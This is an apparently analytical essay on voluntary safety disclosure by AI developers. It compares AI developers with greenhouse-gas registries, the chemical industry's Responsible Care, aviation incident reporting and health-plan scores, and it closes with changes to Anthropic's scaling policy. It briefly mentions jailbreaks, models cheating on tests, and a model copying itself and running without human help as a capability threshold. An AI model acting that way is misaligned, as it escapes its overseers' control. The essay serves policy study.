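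The finding about feedback is harder to dismiss for AI. Unlike someone who buys a bad apple and soon finds out, someone who reads a vague passage in a risk report may never learn what the company left out, and so gets little practice in judging the next one. METR discovered that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was just below the company's threshold. That kind of feedback would teach readers, but it came from rare access to internal data. Scorecards help somewhat, because companies get no credit for what they leave out.

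### How well the model fits AI

Even perfectly sceptical readers would have trouble applying this reasoning to AI safety, because it requires claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a seller who promises ten oranges in a box with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Anyone can count the oranges, but nobody can easily settle what "best" means. A score on a named public test is fairly close to the seller's claim, but a statement that catastrophic risk is "very low" is much closer to the doctor's. Readers who cannot tell whether such a claim is true have no reason to reward it, so a good developer gains little by making it.

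Grossman proposed warranties for such cases. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see when it breaks down, so the maker can promise to pay if it does. If a working car is worth $10,000 to its owner and a broken one $2,000, a full warranty pays the owner $8,000 after a breakdown, and the buyer no longer needs to know the car's quality. A seller that offers less looks as though it expects breakdowns, so in Grossman's model buyers refuse the deal and even a monopolist has to offer full cover.

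An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for certain harms, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. This would work much less well for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and it might be impossible to tell which model had helped an attacker. Grossman's basic model also assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, but a user who jailbreaks an AI model can greatly raise the chance of harm.

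Safety also has many dimensions, which makes selective disclosure easier. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and scores 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. The average is 52.5, but the developer publishes only its best five scores, which average 90. A reader who knows there were 20 tests can work out that the other 15 scores were lower than any published one, but other readers may think the five scores are the whole record. This is why Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect withholding matters. Readers can notice gaps if a company commits in advance to a list of tests or answers a common questionnaire like the one the OECD runs for the G7.

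In the model, everyone also agrees that a higher number is better, but readers of AI disclosures can want opposite things. An AI model that refuses more requests about pathogens will reassure a biosecurity specialist and may annoy a vaccine researcher who pays for it. Evidence that a model can do much of a company's research worries people who fear a loss of control, but it may attract investors. Readers therefore can't assume that disclosing a frightening capability hurt the company, and should be slower to treat the disclosure as proof of candour.

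The most serious difference is that many of the people at risk are not customers. In the model, better safety raises the price a company can charge, but the price of a chatbot subscription does not reflect what safety is worth to non-customers who might die in an engineered pandemic. Suppose customers count only half of a developer's safety quality when deciding what to pay. If disclosure costs 10, a developer at the cut-off compares T/2 − 10 from disclosing with T/4 from staying silent, so the cut-off is 40 instead of 20. If customers count only a fifth, the cut-off reaches 100 and no developer publishes anything, even though every customer correctly infers what silence implies about safety.

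This result depends on publishing having a cost. If it were free, even slight interest among customers would restart the unravelling, so cheap standard formats and free outside tests could do a good deal to encourage disclosure. Insurers, courts and governments can also make a company bear the cost of harms that its customers ignore.

### What else a company gains by disclosing

The simple models cannot explain why companies volunteer bad news. In these models, a developer below the cut-off always stays silent, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in its comparison. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary disclosure models could not account for how often managers at ordinary companies forecast bad results. Smith attributes this to the models' assumption that managers care only about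 the immediate share price.

Managers may want a reputation for candour. If a company has admitted failures before, readers have more reason to believe its good news. OpenAI gained some of this credibility when the blogger thezvi credited it with speaking plainly about the weaknesses of GPT-6.2 Astra. But one blogger's approval is slight evidence that candour benefits a company, and a company can also build such a reputation with little embarrassment by admitting small faults. Models of repeated disclosure, in which a firm weighs immediate embarrassment against later credibility, depend on whether readers remember what the firm disclosed before.

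Business customers may ask for information before they buy. Business-focused companies scored high on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which fits this explanation, but Microsoft and Nvidia also sell to businesses and declined to take part.

**Recruitment** is a plausible motive because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Staff can also compare a public report with what they see at work. Anthropic relies on employees to object if a public risk report omits too much, which shows that it expects staff to read the reports, but not that the reports attract new staff. Evidence on whether researchers choose employers based on their safety disclosures would be much more useful, but it would have to separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of pay, computing power and the work itself.

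The disclosure models assume an audience of investors, who lower a share price when they suspect hidden losses. The warning about automated research in Anthropic's share-offering filing is useful to investors, but it is poor evidence of a motive to disclose voluntarily, because companies that sell shares to the public must by law describe their risks.

A company might also publish to **forestall regulation** or influence its content. The White House commitments were openly intended as a step toward later rules, and signing them gave companies a chance to show they could behave well without a statute. The timing fits this motive, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the government asked and refusing would have looked bad. Anthropic's policy suggests a different motive, since in some circumstances it obliges the company to report what it has done to encourage regulation.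 Encouraging regulation could still serve a company's own interests, because a company that already tests its models and writes long reports would spend much less complying with a law requiring both than a rival that does neither.

Developers may hope to **set norms** for the industry. Kolt and colleagues argue that reporting could build a stronger safety culture and push less cautious companies to invest more in safety. The competitors that published policies within weeks of Anthropic's first one may have followed its example, but a British summit was also approaching, where companies without a policy would have stood out. Under the model, a norm could take hold even without imitation, because each company known to test makes it harder for the rest to stay silent without seeming to hide something.

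Finally, a company may disclose to learn from others. The reciprocal reporting that Kolt and colleagues propose relies on this motive, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share warnings suggests that its members see some value in such exchanges. But these exchanges are private, so the motive explains disclosure between companies better than disclosure to the public.

### Why companies hold information back

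Companies most readily cite their rivals when explaining whether to disclose something. Smith argues that the effect of disclosing good news depends on whether competitors can use it. Revealing a strength that others cannot copy, such as a favourable contract, may make competitors retreat, which gives the company good reason to publish. But revealing an opportunity open to everyone will attract competitors.

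Safety information can be of either kind. A developer loses little by reporting that its model resists jailbreaks well, as long as it doesn't explain how to build the safeguard. But evidence that a particular way of using AI in research doubles the pace of progress would be valuable to every competitor. In the earlier example, the cost of disclosure was fixed, and only the worst developers stayed silent. When rivals can act on good news, the cost rises with the importance of the news, and in some models a firm publishes its middling results and conceals its best ones. Silence about automated research could therefore mean that a company has made very little progress or a great deal.

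Companies' behaviour fits their stated concern. The facts they recently stopped disclosing to the transparency index were mostly about how they build models, where secrecy has obvious commercial value. The argument for secrecy is weaker for test results, because a score on a weapons test reveals much less about how a company trained its model than a list of its chips would.

Publishing some information could harm the public as well as the company, so even a developer with excellent results and no rivals should withhold the details of a pathogen. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions. An incident report could describe the hazardous use without revealing the model's design, and a company could send evidence about dangerous capabilities to a few government bodies with the skill and security to handle it.

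Reporting a near miss can also damage a company's reputation, and the companies that look hardest for their own faults risk the most damage. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the company's name from reports that go to other developers and outside experts, while governments would still see it. They concede that readers may be able to guess the name from the tests described. Anonymity would also prevent a company from getting credit for its candour from readers who cannot identify it.

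Developers may hesitate to go first if their competitors stay silent. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose that each company pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so they probably understood developers' worries well, but they had no data on how often those worries prevent disclosure.

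**Lawsuits** can discourage or encourage disclosure. Publishing a known flaw may give a future plaintiff evidence, which is why Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that take part in official reporting. But a company may also be sued for hiding a flaw. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled a firm that risks litigation if it fails to disclose unfavourable information. The firm publishes less good news, because investors who expect bad news to come out have less reason to fear silence, and the firm has less need to spend money proving that all is well. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

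## How informative was voluntary reporting in other industries?

Other industries have used voluntary reporting for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare companies' voluntary reports with records the same companies had to file by law. Among American electric utilities, emissions rose at the companies that volunteered reports and fell at those that didn't. This contradicts the simplest economic models, in which companies with good results publish them and readers can safely treat silence as bad news.

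### Greenhouse gases: reported cuts and rising emissions

Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992, the US Department of Energy set up a public registry where any organisation could record cuts in its greenhouse gas emissions. *Department of Energy* (1998), a review by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), found that 108 organisations reported in the first year and 142 in the second, many of them electric utilities. They hoped for public goodwill, and for credits they could use if Congress later limited emissions. For 1995 they claimed reductions equivalent to about 184 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 3 per cent of national emissions.

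The department checked whether the reports were clear, consistent and arithmetically correct, but not whether the reductions had happened. A senior person at each company certified that the company had taken appropriate steps to ensure accuracy, and a materially false statement to a federal agency could bring criminal penalties. Companies also rated the accuracy of their own data, and only a quarter of those ratings were "high". Two organisations could claim the same reduction. For example, if a factory installed efficient lighting, the factory and its electricity supplier could both report the saving, though the department believed it spotted most such cases.

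The rules also let companies report on a single project instead of the whole company, and compare their emissions with either a past year or an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted.

Suppose a utility emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It refits one power station, which cuts emissions by 0.5 million tonnes, and expands another, which adds 1.5 million. Its total has risen to 11 million tonnes, but it can report only the refit, as a cut of 0.5 million. It can also estimate that emissions would have reached 12 million tonnes as demand grew without its efficiency measures, and report a cut of 1 million. Neither report contains a false statement, so a penalty for lying would not deter the utility from making either one.

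The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which helped write the guidelines, had argued for rules that would have prevented both reports. It wanted organisations to report on all their operations and to measure reductions from their past emissions. The Department of Energy consulted industry and environmental groups at workshops, then chose looser rules and left out strict verification because it feared that companies would otherwise not take part. Some environmental groups told GAO that companies might exaggerate in the hope of receiving credits, and suggested spot checks and significant penalties.

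According to NRDC, an environmental group, the electricity industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose 20 per cent between 1990 and 1999, while a hundred power companies reported reductions from more than 450 projects. The rise gave reason to doubt the reported reductions, but an industry total cannot show whether emissions grew at the companies that reported them.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compares the reductions utilities reported with their actual emissions. An earlier version of the study, described in Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program*, used eight years of detailed fuel records that utilities had to file with another federal agency. For 323 of the 550 reports examined (59 per cent), actual emissions had risen. In the final study, participants in the registry as a group increased their emissions over time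 while reporting reductions, and non-participants reduced theirs.

A reader who took a company's failure to report as a sign of poor performance would therefore have been wrong. Milgrom's model requires that readers can detect when a company withholds something, but a list of successful projects didn't show what the rest of the company had emitted. The participants were mostly large firms under strong regulatory pressure, so they had more to gain from a good record. Companies under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to take part. Kim and Lyon think this is because the groups regarded the registry as greenwash, meaning publicity that makes a company look greener than it is.

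The registry failed as a source of information, but it probably didn't make utilities dirtier. Taking part had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output), and companies that were growing anyway may have been more inclined to join.

In 2002, when companies had been reporting for seven years, a presidential order called for more accurate and verifiable data. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) followed from that order. Companies never received the credits. Lewis (2025) writes in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, a submission from a free-market advocacy group, that the department decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award them.

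### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry had a worse reputation to repair. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to adopt.

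*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices, but no required level of performance. The code on pollution called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the industry association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

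To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used data from mandatory reports. Since 1987, factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the EPA. The researchers followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each pound released by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly mild solvent. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

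The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than other companies making similar products. In one analysis, once they had joined, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In a second, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership had no statistically significant effect. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made companies worse, because members may have measured their releases more carefully and so appeared to pollute more. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

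Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report great progress while competitors outside the programme improved faster, and only a comparison with them would have shown the difference. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". When every company makes the same promises, the public can no longer learn from how each would have behaved on its own.

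Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found weaknesses in this evidence. The first analysis by King and Lenox did not correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. The second relied on the few plants whose membership changed, and on poor output data. For example, a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

The researchers looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with a particular plant's pollution. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company, because Dow has to do some of the work anyway. The pressure makes Dow's plant in Louisiana more likely to belong to the programme but does not directly change what that plant emits. Comparing plants on this basis separates the effect of membership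 from the effect of the kind of company that joins. The method works only if the clean-up in New Jersey does not also make pollution control cheaper in Louisiana.

Their published estimate, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress. Its exact size is uncertain. In an earlier draft, with fewer plants and a different measure, they found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. Membership did not reduce pollution on average in either the draft or the published paper.

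The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A second statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is again unclear, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

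This may be because an explosion immediately costs the company money, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies that share safety advice will follow it when it also protects their own plants. AI developers have similarly mixed incentives, so a good record on faults that hurt their own customers is poor evidence about catastrophic risks.

### What changed when outside auditors came in

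Self-assessment is an obvious weakness. From 2005 the association, now the American Chemistry Council, instead required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. The council says that all of the more than 250 companies in the American programme undergo audits at their headquarters and plants, and must renew their certification every three years. The auditors work for independent firms that meet the council's criteria, according to its *Illustrating Progress & Performance*.

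This change allowed researchers to study the effect of outside checking almost on its own, by comparing members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for the emissions of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

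These studies cannot exclude a small benefit, but they give good reason to doubt that audits would fix voluntary disclosure, because the results were disappointing even though these audits were compulsory, regular and independent of the company. The most likely reason is that the auditors confirmed that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, and a company can have an excellent system on paper while its emissions stay the same.

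Anthropic's promised annual check of its Responsible Scaling Policy is similarly limited because it covers only procedures. The public would learn more from an audit of an AI developer if the auditor also reran important tests or inspected safeguards in operation.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King identified a second missing element, the power to discipline members. He argues that effective programmes need this power, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation, as well as impartial evaluation. Responsible Care acquired the evaluation, but someone must still be able to act on the faults that auditors find.

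Drawing on work by the political scientist Joseph Rees, King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry association that assesses its members' reactors. The institute twice passed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plants and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But it had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with each other, so the regulator's power may not fully explain the institute's success.

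### Sustainability reports and the choice of figures

Many companies and trade associations now voluntarily publish environmental results, but readers have trouble comparing even consecutive reports from the same source. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that the council's members had cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 45 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 19 per cent since 2017. The 2025 edition instead reported cuts in emissions *intensity*, of 39 and 15 per cent.

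Total emissions and emissions intensity, the amount emitted per tonne of product, can move in opposite directions. If a company cuts its intensity by 15 per cent and raises output by 30 per cent, its total emissions rise by about 10 per cent (0.85 × 1.3 = 1.105). Intensity is a sensible measure of how cleanly a factory works, but total emissions better reflect the pollution its neighbours breathe. A reader who has only the two headline figures cannot tell whether total emissions rose or fell between the editions.

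The council did publish bad news. The 2024 edition reported a 2 per cent rise in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, and noted that 14 per cent more facilities had reported such pollutants. A year later, the council reported a 6 per cent fall. Because the figures don't track a constant group of facilities, readers cannot tell how much of the change came from cleaner production and how much from a change in which facilities reported.

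Both editions also mention that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Responsible Care certification is about management systems, but readers might assume that the auditors had confirmed the emissions figures. The value of outside assurance depends on which statements the assurer examined, and readers can rarely tell that from a logo or a sentence at the bottom of a page.

Participation in a reporting scheme is just as ambiguous. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects climate information that companies volunteer. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?*, a study of large American companies, separates companies that offer only basic transparency from those that manage their emissions and those that have an outsider verify their company-wide total. Counting all of them as companies that "disclose" would hide most of what a reader needs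 to know. The same is true of the AI developers that answered the G7 questionnaire.

### Aviation: reports in exchange for protection

Pilots and other aviation workers, rather than companies, use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and dangerous situations, including their own violations of the rules. The public never learns who wrote the reports.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. NASA explains that people report directly to it, rather than to their employer or the regulator, so that they can count on confidentiality and protection from punishment. An analyst removes anything that could identify the person reporting but keeps the details of what happened.

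The FAA also gives people a reason to report. Someone who has broken a rule can avoid a fine or the loss of their licence under certain conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes two: they must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it, and must have had no violation established against them in the previous five years. A pilot therefore has to decide quickly, before knowing whether anybody else noticed, and cannot keep relying on the system to avoid penalties.

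Pilots have the opposite incentive to the utilities that reported to the greenhouse gas registry. The utilities hoped to be rewarded for good news, so they reported it selectively. A pilot gets protection by admitting a mistake, and cannot build a reputation with an anonymous report.

*CALLBACK*, the safety newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, reports that the system receives more than 10,000 submissions a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It also reports that the system has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that can investigate and correct a hazard. These numbers show that people are willing to report, but they do not measure how many accidents the system has prevented.

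Voluntary reports also cannot show how safe flying is. If reports about a confusing runway sign double in a year, the sign may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have heard that colleagues were reporting it. Even thousands of reports cannot reliably rank airports or airlines, so the public cannot use them to decide which company to trust. The system is good at finding out what can go wrong, and a single report can be enough to get a confusing sign replaced.

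### Which of these features does AI disclosure have?

The table compares the designs, with separate entries for Responsible Care before and after certification. It leaves out sustainability reports because their terms vary widely between companies.

| Feature | Greenhouse gas registry | Responsible Care, self-assessed | Responsible Care, certified | Aviation reporting | Voluntary AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
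| Standard measures | No: companies chose scope and baseline | No: practices, but no required pollution cuts | For management systems, not emissions | No: each report describes one event | Partly: shared tests exist, but few for catastrophic risk |
| Independent checking | Arithmetic and consistency only | None required | Yes, of management systems | Analysts screen each report | Partly: some outside tests and reviews, no full audits |
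| Sanctions | For false statements, not for misleading selection | Expulsion possible, but never used | Certification needed for membership | FAA penalties for violations | None in the White House or Seoul commitments |
| Protection for reporters | None; the lure was future credits | Little; members could cite the code after an accident | Little | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Little: a few company policies and proposals |
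| Audience able to act | Weak: readers could not see whole-company results | Weak: members looked alike | Weak: a certificate does not show emissions | Strong: alerts go to bodies that can fix hazards | Partly: governments and large customers, but not most people at risk |
| Measured result | Emissions rose while participants reported cuts | No gain on pollution, fewer accidents | No discernible gain on emissions or accidents | Many reports and alerts; effect on accidents not measured by these counts | Uneven disclosure; effect on safety unknown |

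The schemes differ in too many ways for the table to prove which feature matters most. Aviation has the strongest protection for reporters and the audience best able to act on their reports, but its results are the hardest to compare with those of the other schemes. Only Responsible Care's certification comes close to testing one feature by itself.

AI developers could copy some parts of aviation's reporting system more easily than others. Kolt and colleagues propose similar reports of near misses, with the company's name removed. But limited immunity is useful to a pilot only because the FAA can take away the pilot's licence, and a government with no penalty to waive has less to offer a developer. The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas most AI proposals concern reports by companies. An engineer who notices a failed safeguard may have more to fear from an employer than from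 a regulator, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest, so a confidential channel for employees would be closer to the aviation system than an agreement among companies. It would also be harder to hide a company's name among a few developers than a pilot's name among 10,000 reports a month.

### Where the comparison breaks down

King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals over a decade because a chemical's toxicity doesn't change from year to year. AI safety has no measures nearly as stable. Test results can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating, Anthropic has redefined its thresholds, and those who score AI transparency have replaced most of their measures. A standard set of figures would make selective disclosure harder, but a developer could fully meet an outdated standard that no longer covered the main dangers.

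Researchers with data on thousands of chemical plants could detect a modest effect, but there are so few frontier developers that researchers studying them would probably miss it. Suppose that six of twelve developers accept outside audits, and that four of the audited companies improve but only two of the others do. If six of the twelve were going to improve anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the audited group 28 per cent of the time. Waiting for disasters would not help much either. King and Lenox did not judge companies by their accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one firm.

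Having few companies can also be an advantage. The nuclear institute was able to know each of its members well, and a regulator or group of evaluators could examine every frontier developer individually, which would be impossible with 1,500 chemical firms.

A harder problem is that AI lacks a second set of figures to check voluntary reports against. Kim and Lyon could expose the registry because utilities had to file their fuel use elsewhere, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because factories had to report their releases to the EPA. If the voluntary reports had been the only record, both programmes would have looked successful. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which only someone with METR's access can repeat.

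## What makes companies keep disclosing, and what makes them stop?

If a developer publishes its results on a bioweapons test this year and leaves the test out next year, readers will ask why. They would not have noticed the omission if the developer had never published the results. This gives companies a reason to keep publishing once they have started, but also a reason not to start.

### The cost of setting a precedent

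Most early theories of disclosure assumed that a firm decides only once whether to disclose. *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) models firms that face the decision repeatedly. In the model, disclosing implicitly commits a firm to disclose similar information later, which makes firms less willing to start.

A two-year example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a developer gains 10 points for publishing a good result. If it has never published, it can hide a bad result without losing points. Once it has published, readers expect another result, and it loses 25 points for a bad one whether or not it publishes it. The developer has a good result this year and an even chance of a good or bad one next year.

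If the company publishes now, it gains 10 points this year and can expect to lose 7.5 next year (half of 10 minus half of 25), for a total of 2.5. If it waits, it gains nothing this year but can expect 5 points next year, because it will publish a good result and hide a bad one. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing would be better if only this year mattered. If the chance of a good result next year is 80 per cent, publishing now is better, with an expected total of 13 points compared with 8 for waiting.

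Companies that expect to keep doing well have the least to fear from setting a precedent of disclosure. But frontier developers are trying to make their models more capable, and more capable models tend to produce more worrying results on tests of dangerous abilities. A promise to disclose those results that is easy to keep while models are weak can become hard to keep within a few years.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives. About 70 per cent of those surveyed agreed that they limited voluntary disclosure to avoid setting a precedent that would be hard to maintain. Fewer said they did so to protect company secrets.

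A firm may disclose every year because it feels bound by its past disclosures, or because it has good news every year. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* tries to separate these explanations using managers' forecasts, and attributes 70.3 per cent of the correlation between a firm's decisions over time to the effect of earlier decisions on later ones. However, investors follow such forecasts closely. Past disclosures probably bind an AI developer less when few readers compare one system card with the last.

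### Health plans that withdrew after low scores

American health insurers in the late 1990s show that a precedent of disclosure can be weak. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits health maintenance organisations (HMOs), collected standard measures of their care, such as the share of heart-attack patients who received a recommended drug. An HMO could submit its scores, refuse to let the committee publish them, and still be eligible for accreditation.

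McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002) followed these plans in a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Of the 329 plans that published scores in 1997, 161 (49 per cent) withdrew the next year. Another 130 plans joined, so the total fell only to 292 despite the high turnover. Of those 292 plans, 67 (23 per cent) withdrew in 1999.

The researchers ranked the plans on nine measures and compared the bottom third with the top third. After adjusting for the type of plan and how it collected its data, they found that the odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for the bottom third in 1998 and 5.7 times as high in 1999. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported the first figure as "between three and four times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 35 per cent of the best plans withdrew, odds 3.6 times as high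 would mean that 66 per cent of the worst did, a little less than twice the share. On the individual measures, the worst plans were between 1.6 and 2.7 times as likely as the best to withdraw in 1998.

The cost of collecting scores can't explain most of the withdrawals, because just over half of the plans that withdrew still collected their scores and sent them to the committee. They withheld them only from the public. McCormick and colleagues think that many plans feared, or knew, that they would score badly again.

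The plans that withdrew had hidden their current scores, so the researchers had to use the previous year's as a guide. They think this probably led them to underestimate the link between low scores and withdrawal, since a plan that had improved would have had good reason to keep publishing. They did not ask executives for their reasons. HealthDay reports that critics objected to the age of the data. That is a fair objection to using the study as a guide to health plans in 2002, but it doesn't affect what the study shows about withdrawal. One of the researchers worked for the campaign group Public Citizen, and the study ends by calling for compulsory reporting.

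Withdrawals also distort the published average. If three health plans score 40, 60 and 80, the average is 60. If the lowest-scoring plan stops publishing, the average rises to 70 although no patient gets better care. An average of AI safety scores would rise in the same way if the lowest-scoring developers stopped publishing.

The plans had begun publishing scores only a year or two earlier, and that precedent did little to keep many of them publishing. Only about a third of all HMOs published scores in 1998, so not publishing was common. A company has little to lose by withholding information its customers don't use, and employers chose plans mainly on cost, while patients seldom used the scores.

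### Why some disclosures last longer than others

Many listed companies used to tell investors each quarter how much they expected to earn, and some later stopped. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found that the main reason was poor performance. Companies often said that quarterly forecasts encouraged short-term thinking, but those that stopped did not noticeably increase their long-term investment. They also published less of other kinds of information about the future.

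In *Is Silence Golden?* (2011), Shuping Chen, Dawn Matsumoto and Shiva Rajgopal found that share prices fell on average when companies announced that they would stop publishing earnings forecasts. Investors took the announcement as a bad sign, as the theory predicts, but some companies still preferred stopping to publishing more bad forecasts.

Technology companies' reports on government requests for user data have lasted better. Google began publishing them in 2010 and Twitter in 2012. Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and Apple followed in 2013, the year Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. These companies wanted to show that they handed over less than people feared. A high number of requests also embarrasses the government at least as much as the company, so these reports are easier to sustain than reports on a company's own failures. Their publication still depends on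 who runs the company. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company, later renamed X, published no full transparency report until September 2024.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended for a different reason. Its members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to publish interim targets. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Republican politicians in the United States accused its members of boycotting fossil fuel companies and threatened them with action under competition law. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. Several large European banks followed, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership body. The shared promise had meant that no bank had to act alone, but after the largest members left, the remaining banks stood out more than those leaving.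 Individual banks could keep their own targets, so the end of the alliance did not necessarily end disclosure.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain why disclosure systems tend to decay. The companies that must disclose bear the costs, so each has a strong interest in weakening the rules. The benefits are spread over many users, few of whom will defend the system. The systems that last and improve usually have organised users, or intermediaries such as analysts and campaign groups, to defend them, and they do better when some disclosing companies gain from them. Most of the systems in the book are compulsory, so voluntary ones probably decay more easily.

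Evaluators, journalists and bloggers already compare successive versions of AI companies' policies. They can embarrass a company, but they cannot quickly raise its costs as investors can.

### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In the original announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

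The pledge was always partly conditional. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic had also loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it admitted several shortfalls from the first year, including finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and omitting basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability from some tests. The new version allowed six months between rounds because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also no longer automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and instead required more testing and faster preparation.

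In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Later that month it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared the day TIME reported that Claude Opus 4 had triggered those safeguards.

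Anthropic recorded these changes in its changelog and gave reasons, so "quietly" is only partly fair. The reason for excluding insiders is sensible for weapons, where the danger comes from many people getting help from an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. But Anthropic reached this view just before the standard took effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had reconsidered the threat or found the standard too hard to meet.

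### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause with risk reports, a roadmap of public goals and a few promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic explained the decision by reviewing what it had hoped the old policy would achieve.

One of Anthropic's hopes was that its policy would force it to build safeguards, and it thinks this worked. It developed classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons because its standard required them. Anthropic also thinks the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and helped shape the first laws on the subject.

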